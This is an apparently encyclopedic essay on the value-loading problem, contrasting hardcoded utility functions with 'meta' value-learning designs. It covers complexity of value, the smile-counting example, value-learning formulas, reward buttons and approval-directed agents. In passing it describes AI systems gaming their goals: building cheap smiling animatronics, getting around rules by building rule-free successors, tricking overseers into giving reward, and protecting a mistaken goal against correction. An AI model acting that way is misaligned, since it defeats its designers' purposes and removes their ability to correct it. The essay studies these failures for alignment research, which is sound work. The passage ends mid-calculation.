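# "Meta" solutions to the value-loading problem: pointing an AI at human values instead of hardcoding a goal

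## The value-loading problem and the case against simple goals

The value-loading problem is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to act on intended values. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would outperform people at nearly everything. Designers can hardcode a goal by specifying in full, before the system is switched on, what it should bring about. In a "meta" solution, they instead specify how the system should find out from people what to value. The case for meta solutions starts from an argument that a hardcoded goal fails whenever it is short enough for a person to write.

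In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the aim as building superintelligences whose goals, once achieved, would turn out well for intelligent life in the long term. This describes the desired outcome but not how a programmer would specify it, which is the problem Bostrom starts from.

### What the programmer has to write

The programmer's task in Bostrom's version is to supply a utility function. A utility function, U, assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for better worlds. An agent that also has estimates of what each action would lead to can score its actions by expected utility:

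EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

The sum runs over all possible worlds w, and P(w | a) is the probability of world w if the agent takes action a. The agent takes the action with the highest score. An action with a 90% chance of a world with utility 10 and a 10% chance of a world with utility −50 scores 4, so the agent prefers an action guaranteed to lead to a world with utility 5. U defines everything the agent pursues. If U assigns two worlds the same number, the agent is indifferent between them, however different they look to a person.

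Nobody can list all the possible worlds, so U has to be a rule that computes the number from a description of the world. Suppose the programmer wants the system to promote happiness. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, and Bostrom points out that defining it with similar words, such as enjoyment or human potential, does not help. The definition has to end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Justice, freedom and ecological balance raise the same difficulty.

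*Superintelligence 20*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, quotes Bostrom on why timing makes value loading harder: an unintelligent system may be unable even to represent a human value, while a superintelligent one may be able to resist attempts to change its motivation. One reader in the group asked what "value loading" covers, since working out what people want, writing it in formal terms and making the result drive the system seem like separate tasks. Another reader used the term only for the last of these. The objections to simple goals are mostly about the difficulty of writing values in formal terms, though a programmer must first know what people want.

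Developers of today's language models do not write utility functions for them. The utility function is an idealisation, useful for asking what a very capable system would do if it pursued a goal exactly as written.

### Complexity of value

The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal, including making paperclips, so intelligence alone would not guarantee good values. Even if this is true, good goals could still be easy to write. If the right thing to do could be specified in a few lines of code, a programmer could type them in.

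The complexity-of-value thesis is the further claim that no such few lines exist. Its fullest statement is *Complexity of value*, an article by Yudkowsky and others on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. According to the thesis, an AI could do right without looking at humans any further only if its preferences contained a large amount of information. This amount is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A million zeros in a row have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

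The intuition comes from the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things many people and cultures value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, just distribution, freedom, peace, adventure, novelty and a good reputation. Readers may want to shorten it by treating freedom, for example, as only a means to happiness, and Arbital tests this idea by looking for a better means to the same end. A weak happiness-maximiser might nudge people towards freedom, but a powerful one could score higher by creating a large number of brains fixed at maximum happiness, with no need for freedom. Anyone who thinks that outcome lacks something values freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

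Arbital derives the thesis from three narrower claims: intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility. The support for them is uneven.

Intrinsic complexity is the claim that what people value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. For example, someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to a machine would have to correct it repeatedly. The machine might first propose a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre and, after more corrections, a person living in a perfect simulation. When told that relationships should be with real people, it would ask what makes a relationship good. Each correction adds something that the earlier ones did not settle.

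According to this argument, factual reasoning is different because it has a compact core (prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence), which is why brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later work out general relativity. If value has no such core, a system that gets familiar moral problems right may still get an unfamiliar one wrong.

Frankena's list makes intrinsic complexity plausible as a description of what people now want. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) looked for stronger evidence in cognitive science. In one experiment they cite, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Few noticed, and the rest gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected. Studies of how the brain encodes value found that habit-based and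 goal-directed processes interact, and that values shift with a moving reference point. These findings are evidence against the idea that people could simply dictate their values to a programmer. They are weaker evidence that no simple rule underlies those values, because a complicated mechanism can compute a simple function, as when a pocket calculator uses thousands of transistors to add.

### The counting argument

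Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce these many facts to one elegant principle will fail. Jeremy Bentham proposed pleasure as the principle, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the compression of sensory data, from which curiosity and a love of beauty would follow. Arbital acknowledges that no central proof covers every such attempt, but gives a probabilistic reason to expect them to fail: fewer than 1 in 1024 strings of 1000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes.

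The figure of 1 in 1024 is true but far too modest. A byte is eight bits, so there are 2^8000 strings of 1000 bytes. There are 2^7920 strings of 990 bytes, and counting all the shorter ones adds less than half a percent. Each compressed string unpacks to at most one original, so the share of 1000-byte strings that can shrink to 990 bytes or fewer is at most about 2^7920 / 2^8000 = 2^−80, or roughly one in 10^24. 1 in 1024 is 2^−10, which would fit a saving of ten bits, so someone probably mixed up bits and bytes. For compression down to 10 bytes, the share is about 2^−7920.

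The corrected calculation makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the count holds for strings drawn at random, with every string equally likely. Human values are not a random string. Evolution, culture and argument produced them, and such processes leave regularities. Nearly all strings as long as a novel are incompressible, yet ordinary software shrinks a novel to less than half its size. Similarly, a few equations and starting values reproduce a century of planetary positions that would fill a thick book of tables.

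The counting argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes that all value reduces to a simple principle, such as data compression. Short principles are scarce compared with the things one might want them to describe, so the proposal needs specific evidence, and the principle's elegance doesn't count as evidence. The thesis that value is complex also allows for a fair amount of regularity, since a description of value that shrank from 1000 bytes to 500 would still be much longer than a slogan.

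Even a very short description of human values might be useless. Arbital describes a hypothetical small program that finds human-like values by re-running evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. Value would then be simple if judged by length alone, but the program would need impossible amounts of computing power and would do terrible things to the species it created. The official version of the thesis is therefore narrower than the slogan: within the methods that AI developers could feasibly and acceptably use, nobody has a reliably knowable way to state a goal briefly and get enough of the possible value from it.

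### Fragility, and a machine that counts smiles

Fragility is the claim that a nearly complete description of human values would do much worse than a complete one, which makes the length of the description more of a worry. On this view, if an exact 1000-byte specification of a good life lost 50 bytes, the result might be worth nothing rather than 95% of the original, for instance because the missing bytes held the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy it. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) adopts the claim from Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) and explicitly treats it as an assumption. The support for it consists of worked examples, the best known of which starts from a proposal that someone made in earnest.

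Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, argued that laws for robots, such as Isaac Asimov's, would always be ambiguous, and worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed giving machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the trained recogniser into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded those machines and unhappiness punished them. The goal would be fixed once the engineers had wired in the recogniser, even though the recogniser itself was learned.

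Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the possible outcomes by three quantities:

- the number of human-shaped objects that show what looks like positive emotion;
- their average size;
- their average moral worth.

Nearly all of human experience falls in one small region of this space, where the smiling figures are people about two metres tall. There, the number of smiles is a decent guide to how well things are going. The recogniser learned from examples in that region, and its designers' intuitions come from it too.

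The goal, however, mentions only the number. Suppose the system has a fixed stock of matter and energy R, and each figure costs an amount c that rises with its size s and its moral worth m (a mind needs a nervous system or something that does the same work). The system can then make

n = R / c(s, m)

figures, and it gets the most figures by making each as cheap as possible. A figure two centimetres tall has a hundredth of a person's height and about a millionth of the volume. The matter in one person yields a million such figures, each with a painted smile and nothing behind it. The score rises a millionfold while moral worth falls to zero. Soares concludes that the system would mostly produce cheap animatronics.

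Soares explains why the best point lies at the edge by analogy with linear programming, where the objective and the limits are both linear and a maximum provably occurs at a corner of the permitted region. With other kinds of objective, the maximum can lie in the interior. A designer could, for example, add a term to the goal that peaks at a height of two metres, which would keep size where it should be. Moral worth would still go to zero unless the goal also had a term for it, and nobody knows how to write that term.

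The more general reason, which Soares takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that an optimiser often pushes the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. It does so whenever they trade off against the variables in the objective, as size and moral worth do because both require matter. Bostrom calls the result perverse instantiation, an outcome that satisfies the goal as written but defeats its author's purpose. The system interprets the goal correctly, but the goal leaves out most of what its author cared about.

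Hibbard's column is more careful than the version critics usually attack. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, since a machine might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother's love, which attends to each child. This does not fix the proposal, because a machine that attends to each smiling figure still depends on the recogniser to determine which figures count. Soares records that Hibbard acknowledged the flaw in 2012, in a note titled *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*.

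### Why prohibitions do not mend the goal

Most people who see this example want to fix it by adding rules, but each rule blocks only one way of getting a high count of smiles, and the system still maximises the count. If the smiles had to come from real humans, the system could no longer build animatronics, but it might drug people instead. If drugs were also forbidden, Soares argues, it would turn to the closest remaining alternative, such as stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly.

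Let A be the set of plans available to the system and F the set of plans that the designers forbid. The unpatched system picks the highest-scoring plan in A, and the patched system picks the highest-scoring plan in A that is not in F. The patch does not change the scores of the remaining plans, so it works only if F contains every bad plan that scores above the best good one. To list those plans, the designers would need an account of good and bad outcomes, and they resorted to prohibitions because they lacked one. They would also need to have thought of every plan that a more capable planner could find. Soares adds that even if the search for loopholes found none, it would be imprudent to build a machine that keeps searching for them.

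Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a capable machine has reason to get around any rule outside its goal system, perhaps by building another machine that lacks the rule, because the rule is an obstacle to its goal. Putting a rule such as "do not harm humans" inside the goal system requires definitions of "harm" and "human", which raises the same problem as defining "happiness".

Switching to another short goal does not obviously help either. Muehlhauser and Helm argue, for example, that a machine minimising human suffering could painlessly kill everybody, and that one maximising the satisfaction of desires could rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. They admit that they cannot show that every moral theory would go wrong, and they name more than a dozen that they leave untested, including rule utilitarianism and several forms of Kantian ethics. However many simple goals fail,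 that is only inductive evidence that the next one will fail too.

These are thought experiments, but Soares recounts a small real case. In a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit. On an abstract model of the circuit board with every feature that people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced an oscillator, but on the physical board it turned the printed tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The algorithm was crude and nothing of value was at stake, but it still found a relevant dimension that its designers had missed.

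### The doubt about reflection

The most serious objection comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and ethics. He accepts that people's present desires are complicated but questions whether they are the right thing to measure. He distinguishes apparent values from those a person would endorse in reflective equilibrium, the state in which general principles and particular judgements have been adjusted until they no longer conflict. Evolution explains why apparent values are complicated, but it gives no reason to expect all of that complexity to survive reflection. Dai feels boredom, for example, but after thinking it over sees no clear reason to have it as a value. If reflection removed enough of the complexity, the remaining values might be simple, and someone might discover them and write them down within a few decades.

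Muehlhauser and Helm hold that current values are complex, but they write that values after reflection "might be simpler and easier to specify". According to *Superintelligence 20*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that confidence in the complexity of value is closely tied to moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think, and that most academic philosophers are not anti-realists. If there are moral facts, they might be as compact as the laws of physics. A commenter there replied that morality could as easily resemble history, geography or zoology, which, unlike physics, are not simple, but neither analogy is strong evidence about how complex morality is.

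A better reply to Dai is that a "simple" ethics is complicated once it is fully specified. A utilitarian might hold that only pleasure and pain matter. Before anyone could run her theory as a program, she would have to decide which physical processes count as pleasure and whether a larger number in a memory register means more of it. She would also have to decide whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, whether to maximise the total or the average, and how to compare infinite worlds. A different answer to any of these questions can change which future the theory ranks best. The theory fits in a sentence only because it leaves these questions to the reader. Some values, such as protecting loved ones, also seem likely to survive reflection because people who hold them would want to keep them.

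Dai's doubt is still a reason to be less confident that ideal values are intrinsically complex and incompressible. But it gives little help to a programmer who wants to hardcode a goal today. Even if a simple formula for those values exists, nobody can yet identify it, so it is not "reliably knowable" and the careful version of the thesis stands for now. And if fragility holds, the more powerful the machine, the more dangerous it is to give it a confident guess at the formula.

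A short program might still lead a system to good values by pointing it to the people who hold them. This would be a meta solution, and the thesis, in Arbital's wording, rules out only a "simple and non-meta solution".

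## What makes a solution "meta"

Meta solutions, as Yudkowsky uses the term, "add a level of indirection". In a non-meta solution, the programmer decides that "The One True Goal is X, which I shall now hardcode". He explained the distinction to a reader of Arbital's article on complexity of value, who had guessed that a meta solution meant a copy of a person, accurate to the neuron or molecule, that the AI could run and keep querying. Yudkowsky meant something wider, and gave three examples. The first was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want, where its wishes agree, if people knew more and thought longer. The second was an AI that learns values from labelled data and asks about the ambiguities it detects, and the third was a "Do-What-I-Mean genie" that models human minds and desires.

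The reader's guess was too narrow. Querying a copied brain is one way to add indirection, but the level of detail in the copy doesn't determine whether a solution is meta. A system whose only information about its operator came from a questionnaire would be just as meta. The explicit definition the reader asked for has to specify the indirection.

### A definition

Arbital's *Object-level vs. indirect goals* defines an object-level goal as one that involves no indirection, that needs no further observation or computation to be fully specified, and that the agent evaluates directly on things or events in its model of the world. Eating apples, winning a chess game, and maximising happiness under a fixed definition of happiness all qualify. "Observe Alice, model what she wants, then do that" does not, because it is a method for finding out which events are good, and the goal isn't fully specified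 until the system has observed Alice. A rule that learns a category from labelled examples also fails, because different labels would produce a different goal.

In symbols, the program of a hardcoded design contains the utility function U. The program of a meta design contains a rule M, the meta-rule, and the system obtains its goal by applying the rule to data D about people:

U = M(D)

D might consist of what people say, what they choose, how they label examples or how their brains are wired. One way to tell the designs apart would be to run the same program among people who want different things. A meta system would end up with a different standard of success. A hardcoded happiness-maximiser would keep the same standard, though it might act differently because different things would make those people happy.

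This distinction is separate from the one between ends and means. Advancing a pawn to the eighth row is only a means to winning at chess, but it is still an object-level goal because the agent can check it against the board without asking anyone.

One objection is that a meta design also hardcodes a goal, namely "carry out M". *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) calls a version of this puzzle "Hume's dilemma". If an agent revises its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Petersen answers that reasoning can make a vague end more specific, as when people work out what happiness means for them. A demand for overall coherence guides this reasoning, and Petersen considers that demand too formal to count as a goal itself.

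The definition can be used without that answer. Designers of a meta system write down M, which may stay fixed forever, but they don't write down which outcomes are good. The complexity-of-value thesis is about the difficulty of specifying good outcomes.

### How a short rule can yield a long goal

Let K(U) be the Kolmogorov complexity of U, and K(U | D) the length of the shortest program that produces U when D is available to it as input. One such program consists of M plus some fixed instructions for running M on D, and the shortest program cannot be longer than that one. So

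K(U | D) ≤ K(M) + c

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language and not on U. If the program has to contain D as well, the bound becomes

K(U) ≤ K(M) + K(D) + c

Suppose a good utility function takes at least a billion bits to write down and M takes 100,000. Ignoring the constant, D must then contain at least 999.9 million bits. Human values remain just as complex, but the meta design gets that complexity from people, much as a thirty-character web address can bring up an encyclopedia.

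Yudkowsky's 2017 Arbital page *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* argues that all the information needed to specify value must in some sense be inside human brains, because people cannot even talk about a value that their brains do not point to. This does not settle how long a rule for reading out that information would have to be. The page also considers a more modest rule, one that only identifies a limited task safely, such as using nanotechnology to make a single strawberry and then stopping with few side effects. It gives no strong reason to think that such a rule must be long.

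The inequality does not show that a short M exists, because D can contain the right answer even if there is no short way to pick it out. A list of all 1000-bit strings contains every 1000-bit message, but specifying a message's position in the list usually takes about 1000 bits. A brain is far more orderly than such a list, but it holds cravings, habits, half-abandoned principles and wishes its owner is ashamed of, and M has to determine which of them count as values. If that takes many separate decisions, M will be long.

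K also doesn't measure how much computing M would need or whether anyone could recognise a correct M. According to Arbital, nobody had proposed satisfactory pseudocode for any variant of the problem, even in principle. The description-length argument removes one reason to think value loading is hopeless, but M still has to be found.

### The sealed envelope

Bostrom illustrates value learning with a thought experiment. Someone writes down a description of some values and seals it in an envelope. An AI with roughly human intelligence receives the final goal of realising, as far as possible, the values described in the envelope. It cannot see the paper, but it can form hypotheses about what is written there and assign each a probability. It has a motive to find out more, since a better guess helps it achieve its goal. As it learns, its beliefs about what the final goal requires change, but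 the goal itself stays the same.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had already proposed agents of this type, which he called value learners. A value learner can maximise a utility function that it does not know at the start, provided that its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the rule for choosing an action in this form:

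EU(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w) ]

Here e is the evidence so far, each u is a candidate utility function, and C(u) is the statement that u is the correct one. This formula replaces the U(w) in the ordinary expected-utility formula with an average over the candidates, each weighted by the probability that it is correct in world w.

Suppose the envelope concerns an empty plot of land. The AI gives a probability of 0.7 that the envelope's author wanted a garden and 0.3 that they wanted a library. It can fill the plot with a garden, or it can build a small library with a garden around it, and it is certain of each action's outcome.

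| Action | Score if the garden goal is correct | Score if the library goal is correct | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden only | 10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0 |
| Library with a garden | 7 | 8 | 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.3 |

The AI builds the library with a garden, although the garden alone scores higher under the more likely goal. If the AI then found a letter in which the author complained about libraries, and it raised the probability of the garden goal to 0.9, the garden alone would average 9.0 and the library with a garden 7.1, so the AI would plant only a garden.

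The AI's choice also depends on how large a unit of one goal is compared with a unit of the other. Evidence about which goal is correct does not determine this exchange rate, so M has to set it. In the example, halving both scores in the library column would not change the ranking under the library goal, since 4 is still more than 0. But at the original probabilities, the library with a garden would then score only 6.1, and the AI would choose the garden.

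Armstrong shows why the probability of correctness must depend on the world w. His agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it gives equal probability to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can also ask which is correct before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths, because their expected score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while the cake's is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to learn that cake is right and score 1 by baking one, or that death is right and score 3 by causing three. Its expected score is then 2, so it asks.

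A small error in the formula reverses this. If the agent judges both futures by its current 50-50 split, the single cake is worth 0.5 and the three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking scores an average of 1, less than the 1.5 for causing the deaths without asking, so the agent prefers not to ask. It is using its uninformed standards to judge what it would do once informed. With the correct formula, an agent that can neither predict nor influence the answer welcomes it.

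Once the designers have fixed the rule for P(C(u) | w), the bracket in the formula assigns a single number to every complete world, so the agent has a fixed utility function, which makes the design look less meta. If M is short, that function also has a short description. This does not refute the complexity-of-value thesis, which is restricted to "non-meta" functions and so excludes those that nobody can evaluate without first finding out about the people in w. Whether a design is meta therefore depends on how the designers specified the goal, and cannot be determined from the agent's scores.

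The main gap in the proposal is the evidence rule, which Bostrom calls the value criterion. The rule looks easy in the envelope example because the answer is written on a piece of paper, but no such paper exists for human values. Petersen writes that the approach "pushes most of the problem back a step", since it remains a mystery how designers could specify a detailed value criterion or how its probabilities would change with evidence. He also repeats Bostrom's admission that the computation is wildly intractable.

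### Freezing, deferring and carrying out a process

"Learning values from people" can describe designs that behave very differently. A system might collect data until some date, compute U and then maximise it without consulting anyone again. *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses learning a utility function good enough to optimise in this way, and lists practical problems that its idealised setting leaves out, such as the system acting on the function before learning has converged, or a change in circumstances making the learned function invalid. Hibbard's recogniser of happy faces was a proposal of this kind. Once U is fixed, the system is in much the same position as one with a hardcoded goal, except that nobody wrote the goal and it may be too long for anyone to read.

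A system can also keep M running, so that its goal at any time depends on everything people have said and done up to then. If they change their minds or notice a mistake, the goal changes too. One commenter on Arbital's article thought this was the distinction that mattered, because the main question is whether people are confident enough about what they want to commit irrevocably to a concrete specification in the near future. They plainly aren't, and the commenter added that they still wouldn't be if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible. Under this distinction, a system that learns a goal and then freezes it is grouped with systems whose goals are hardcoded.

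The value-learning formula does not by itself guarantee this kind of deference. An agent that follows it asks questions because the answers might change its choice. Once the agent is certain that the envelope describes a garden, it gains nothing by asking more questions, and it will ignore an author who shouts that it has made a mistake, unless it treats the shouting as evidence. Deference lasts only if the agent never becomes fully certain or if M gives people a say for some other reason.

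An AI's data about human values can be fixed without its goal being fixed. In a passage that *Superintelligence 20* reproduces, Ernest Davis, a critic of Bostrom's book, suggests choosing admirable people who are now dead and having the AI read their biographies. The AI would then be forbidden to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Davis wanted them dead so that the AI could not manipulate their preferences. They would supply no new data, but the AI would still have to consult the record of their lives for each new plan.

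When M describes a process, such as a thousand simulated citizens debating for a century, the designers must also choose whether the AI values carrying out the process or values whatever the process would recommend. An AI that values carrying it out must run the whole debate, even if it could predict the result in an afternoon and even if the simulated citizens would suffer. An AI that values the recommendation would run the debate only if that were a good way to find out the result. It could also avoid harming the citizens if it expected them to condemn such harm.

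The second option seems better because designers usually want the result, but it leaves everyone relying on the AI's prediction of a debate that never took place. Voters would not accept a government that cancelled an election because the polls were accurate, and anyone who feels the same way about the debate has a reason to want it held.

### Cases near the boundary

**A reward button.** In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise a reward signal, which could come from people pressing a button whenever the agent does well. Petersen relays Bostrom's objection that the signal is then effectively the final goal, so a machine rewarded for camera images of paperclips may learn to stare at photographs of them. People control the button, but the goal of maximising the signal is hardcoded and stays the same whoever they are.

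A meta design can also use the same button. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. *Superintelligence 21*, the same reading group's notes on value learning, gives the example of an owner who calls various actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might try to hear the word as often as possible, whereas a value learner treats the word as evidence about something else, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make that evidence less reliable.

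One commenter on *Superintelligence 21* thought the difference was illusory, because "whatever makes the owner say friendly" fits the training record as well as the intended meaning does. Another replied that if the AI believes friendliness causes the owner to say the word, it will see no point in forcing the owner to say it. The two commenters were talking about different designs. Whether a button-trained system is meta depends on what the presses count as evidence of under M, and if the training procedure leaves this open, it has not yet determined M.

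Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm people, is an object-level prohibition. His Second Law, which tells the robot to obey people, is indirect because what the robot pursues depends on its orders. A robot governed by both follows a crude meta-rule (do what the order literally describes), subject to a hardcoded ban on harm.

**"Maximise approval."** If approval means the number of favourable ratings received, this is the reward button again. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different design, quoted in *Superintelligence 21*. His agent, Arthur, estimates how highly an overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The design is indirect because what Arthur does depends on Hugh's judgement. But M here ranks actions instead of producing a utility function over worlds, and Christiano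 presents the design as an alternative to loading values at all. The definition has to allow M(D) to rank either actions or worlds. Which one it ranks affects what the agent does. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

The instruction "Do what is morally right" is indirect, since it tells the system to find out what is right. Whether it is a meta solution in the sense of U = M(D) depends on what morality is. If moral facts depend on what people would endorse, the system has to study people, but if they hold regardless of what anyone thinks, it might discover them without learning anything about people.

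Other proposals are indirect but don't derive the AI's goal from data about people. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) considers giving an AI the goal of following the lead of other superintelligences that might exist elsewhere in the universe or beyond it. He offers this "Hail Mary" as a fallback in case nobody works out how to implement CEV in time, in the hope that some of those minds have values close enough to human ones. Arbital's article is slightly inconsistent about such designs. It describes a non-meta AI as one that does without "further looking at humans", which would make the Hail Mary non-meta, but in Yudkowsky's reply, anything with a level of indirection is meta. "Indirect" is a better name for the wider class, and "meta solution" is better reserved for designs that get their goal from data about people.

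A programmer who types "Be nice" has not written a rule for finding anything out, so there is no M. The phrase could become part of such a rule. *Superintelligence 21* mentions a proposal by Yudkowsky in which the AI values F, where F is whatever people are talking about when they use a certain word. If the word is "niceness", D is the record of how people use it, and M has to specify what makes a word refer to one thing and not another, which is where all the difficulty lies. "Do what I mean" also lacks an M until somebody specifies how the system should work out what the speaker means.

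Christiano also made a proposal close to the Arbital reader's guess. According to *Superintelligence 21*, the AI would adopt the value function that a virtual human would report after receiving a great deal of computing power and the ability to copy himself. The virtual human is defined mathematically as the simplest system that would match high-resolution data about a real person, so nobody has to understand how that person's brain works. The AI's program is complete from the start, and the AI need not observe any living person afterward. The design is still meta because the designers have not specified which outcomes are good, and the AI must do a vast amount of further computing to find out. The proposal is not a counterexample to the complexity of value, because the program is short only if one leaves out the data about the person.

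### Degrees of directness

Bostrom distinguishes direct specification, in which designers state the values, from indirect normativity. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Indirect normativity* describes the indirect approach as specifying values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Designs can be ordered by how much they leave to the system, so the division between the two approaches is not clean.

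| Design | What the designers settle | What the system must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded utility function | Which outcomes are good, and by how much | Facts and means |
| Learned preferences, added up by a fixed ethical theory | That preferences count, and how to combine them | What each person prefers |
| Distilled judgement: an AI imitates people, then helps them to deliberate, and the cycle repeats | Whom to imitate, and how they deliberate | What they conclude |
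| Extrapolated volition | What counts as an improvement in knowledge and thought | What people would want after it, including their ethical theory |
| Correct morality | That morality is to be followed | Whether there are moral facts, and what they require |
| "Be nice" with no method attached | A word | What the word means and everything that follows from it |

The steps between the rows are uneven. A designer who has a system learn preferences and then maximise their sum has taken a position on utilitarianism and on how to compare populations of different sizes. A designer who uses distilled judgement leaves both questions open, so there is plenty of room for other approaches between the second and third rows. For example, a designer could let people's judgement develop under such a process but fix in advance a few preferences that the process may not discard.

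The usual argument for moving down the table is that a system much more capable than its designers would probably reason better than they do about most things, perhaps including ethics. The designers also can't make mistakes on questions they leave to the system. This argument is strong against the top row, where they are almost certain to make a mistake.

Designs in the lower rows leave more open, so they give less guidance on how to build them. Bostrom illustrates the trade-off with two goals. Computing as many digits of π as possible would be fairly easy to program but unsafe to pursue. Implementing humanity's CEV might turn out well, but it is far beyond anyone's present ability to code. The goal in the bottom row is the extreme case, since it would be excellent if the system carried it out but gives a programmer nothing to start from.

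Moving down the table does not free designers from ethical choices either. What people say they want, what they choose, what they later regret and what they would want on reflection mostly agree in everyday life. They may disagree completely in the unprecedented circumstances a powerful AI could create, and M has to follow one of them or combine them somehow. One reply is to have the AI serve its operators' present wishes and let society, rather than a mechanism, work out its deeper values later, at its own pace. This postpones most of the philosophy, though designers must still decide who the operators are and what to do when they disagree.

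Designers might also try to avoid choosing M by having the system learn that too. Arbital calls this a meta-meta rule and gives only the beginnings of one proposal for it: set up a channel through which people signal that the system is correct, then search for programs that predict the signal. The people operating the channel are fallible, and the system can interfere with them. Testing the resulting rule would not be enough, because even "Something good has just happened if the humans smiled" would pass many small tests. Designers would have little reason to trust the rule outside those tests unless it were short and clear enough for them to read.

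## Why objections to hardcoded goals do not carry over unchanged

The complexity of value is a strong reason not to hardcode a simple goal. It is a much weaker reason to reject a meta solution, however simple the meta-rule. The argument for treating them differently has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The complexity-of-value thesis concerns AI systems that have to do right without looking any further at people.
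2. A short rule can pick out a complicated goal if people hold the missing information and the system can read it.
3. Complexity alone therefore counts against a simple hardcoded goal but not against a meta solution. Designers have to judge a meta solution by whether its rule picks out the right goal.

Arbital's statement of the thesis includes the first premise. The thesis is about an AI that must be complete when its programmers stop working on it.

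The facts that defeat a short goal also make learning harder, so this premise doesn't show that designs that do look at people will work. Suppose again that an exact definition of a good life takes 1000 bytes. A system can learn it only from data that depend on every one of those bytes. If the data leave 50 bytes undetermined, 2^400 definitions fit them equally well, and if value is fragile, most of those may be worthless. Four hundred well-chosen yes-or-no questions could identify the right one, but the system would first have to notice what the data had left out.

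The second premise requires people to hold the right information. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think it "far from obvious" that designers should align AI with human preferences, since some people are sociopaths and sadists. But a meta solution need not count every preference. Its rule could follow only what a person would endorse on reflection, though a consistent sadist might still endorse cruelty. A rule that excludes cruel wishes would contain a moral judgement that the designers wrote by hand. Handling such preferences therefore makes M longer and more contestable, but this doesn't show that people lack the right information.

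The system must also be able to use the information. According to Arbital's page on meta-rules, nobody had suggested a realistic scheme for specifying any goal in terms of a world model flexible enough to describe the physical universe. An AI might predict perfectly what its operator will say about dogs while representing the world as particles and fields, with nothing labeled "dog". The page allows one exception: programmers could wait until the AI's world model is advanced enough, inspect it, and write the preferences by hand in its terms. But that would be hardcoding a goal again, and the programmers would have to specify all of its complexity themselves.

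The conclusion is modest, as a deliberately bad rule shows. Suppose a rule M correctly infers what people value and produces a good utility function U. Adding a minus sign to its output gives a new rule that produces −U, which ranks the worst outcomes first. The two rules are almost the same length, and both are short programs that produce very complicated goals, so we can't use complexity to distinguish the good rule from the bad one.

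### What carries over from the case against simple goals

The objection that hardcoded goals are fragile applies here almost unchanged, since a tiny error in M can do as much harm as that minus sign. Arbital therefore recommends that systems with complex and fragile values have some way of recovering from errors. In a highly intelligent system, this has to include a preference for accepting correction, because a system without one would have reason to protect its mistaken goal.

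A learned goal can also lead to extreme outcomes. Hibbard's smile-counting machine got size and moral worth wrong because its goal included neither. If the data contain no information about some variable, a system that maximises the learned goal can set that variable to whatever value best serves the goal.

The case against prohibitions changes more. For a hardcoded smile-counter, a ban on drugging people removes one plan and leaves every other score as it was. A system that learns its goal can treat the ban as evidence. Suppose it gives equal probability to a "smiles" hypothesis, that people want smiles however they come about, and a "chosen lives" hypothesis, that people want lives they would choose for themselves. It estimates that people would ban drugging with a probability of 5% if the smiles hypothesis were true and 90% if the chosen-lives hypothesis were. Once they ban it, the probability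 of the smiles hypothesis falls to

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.05

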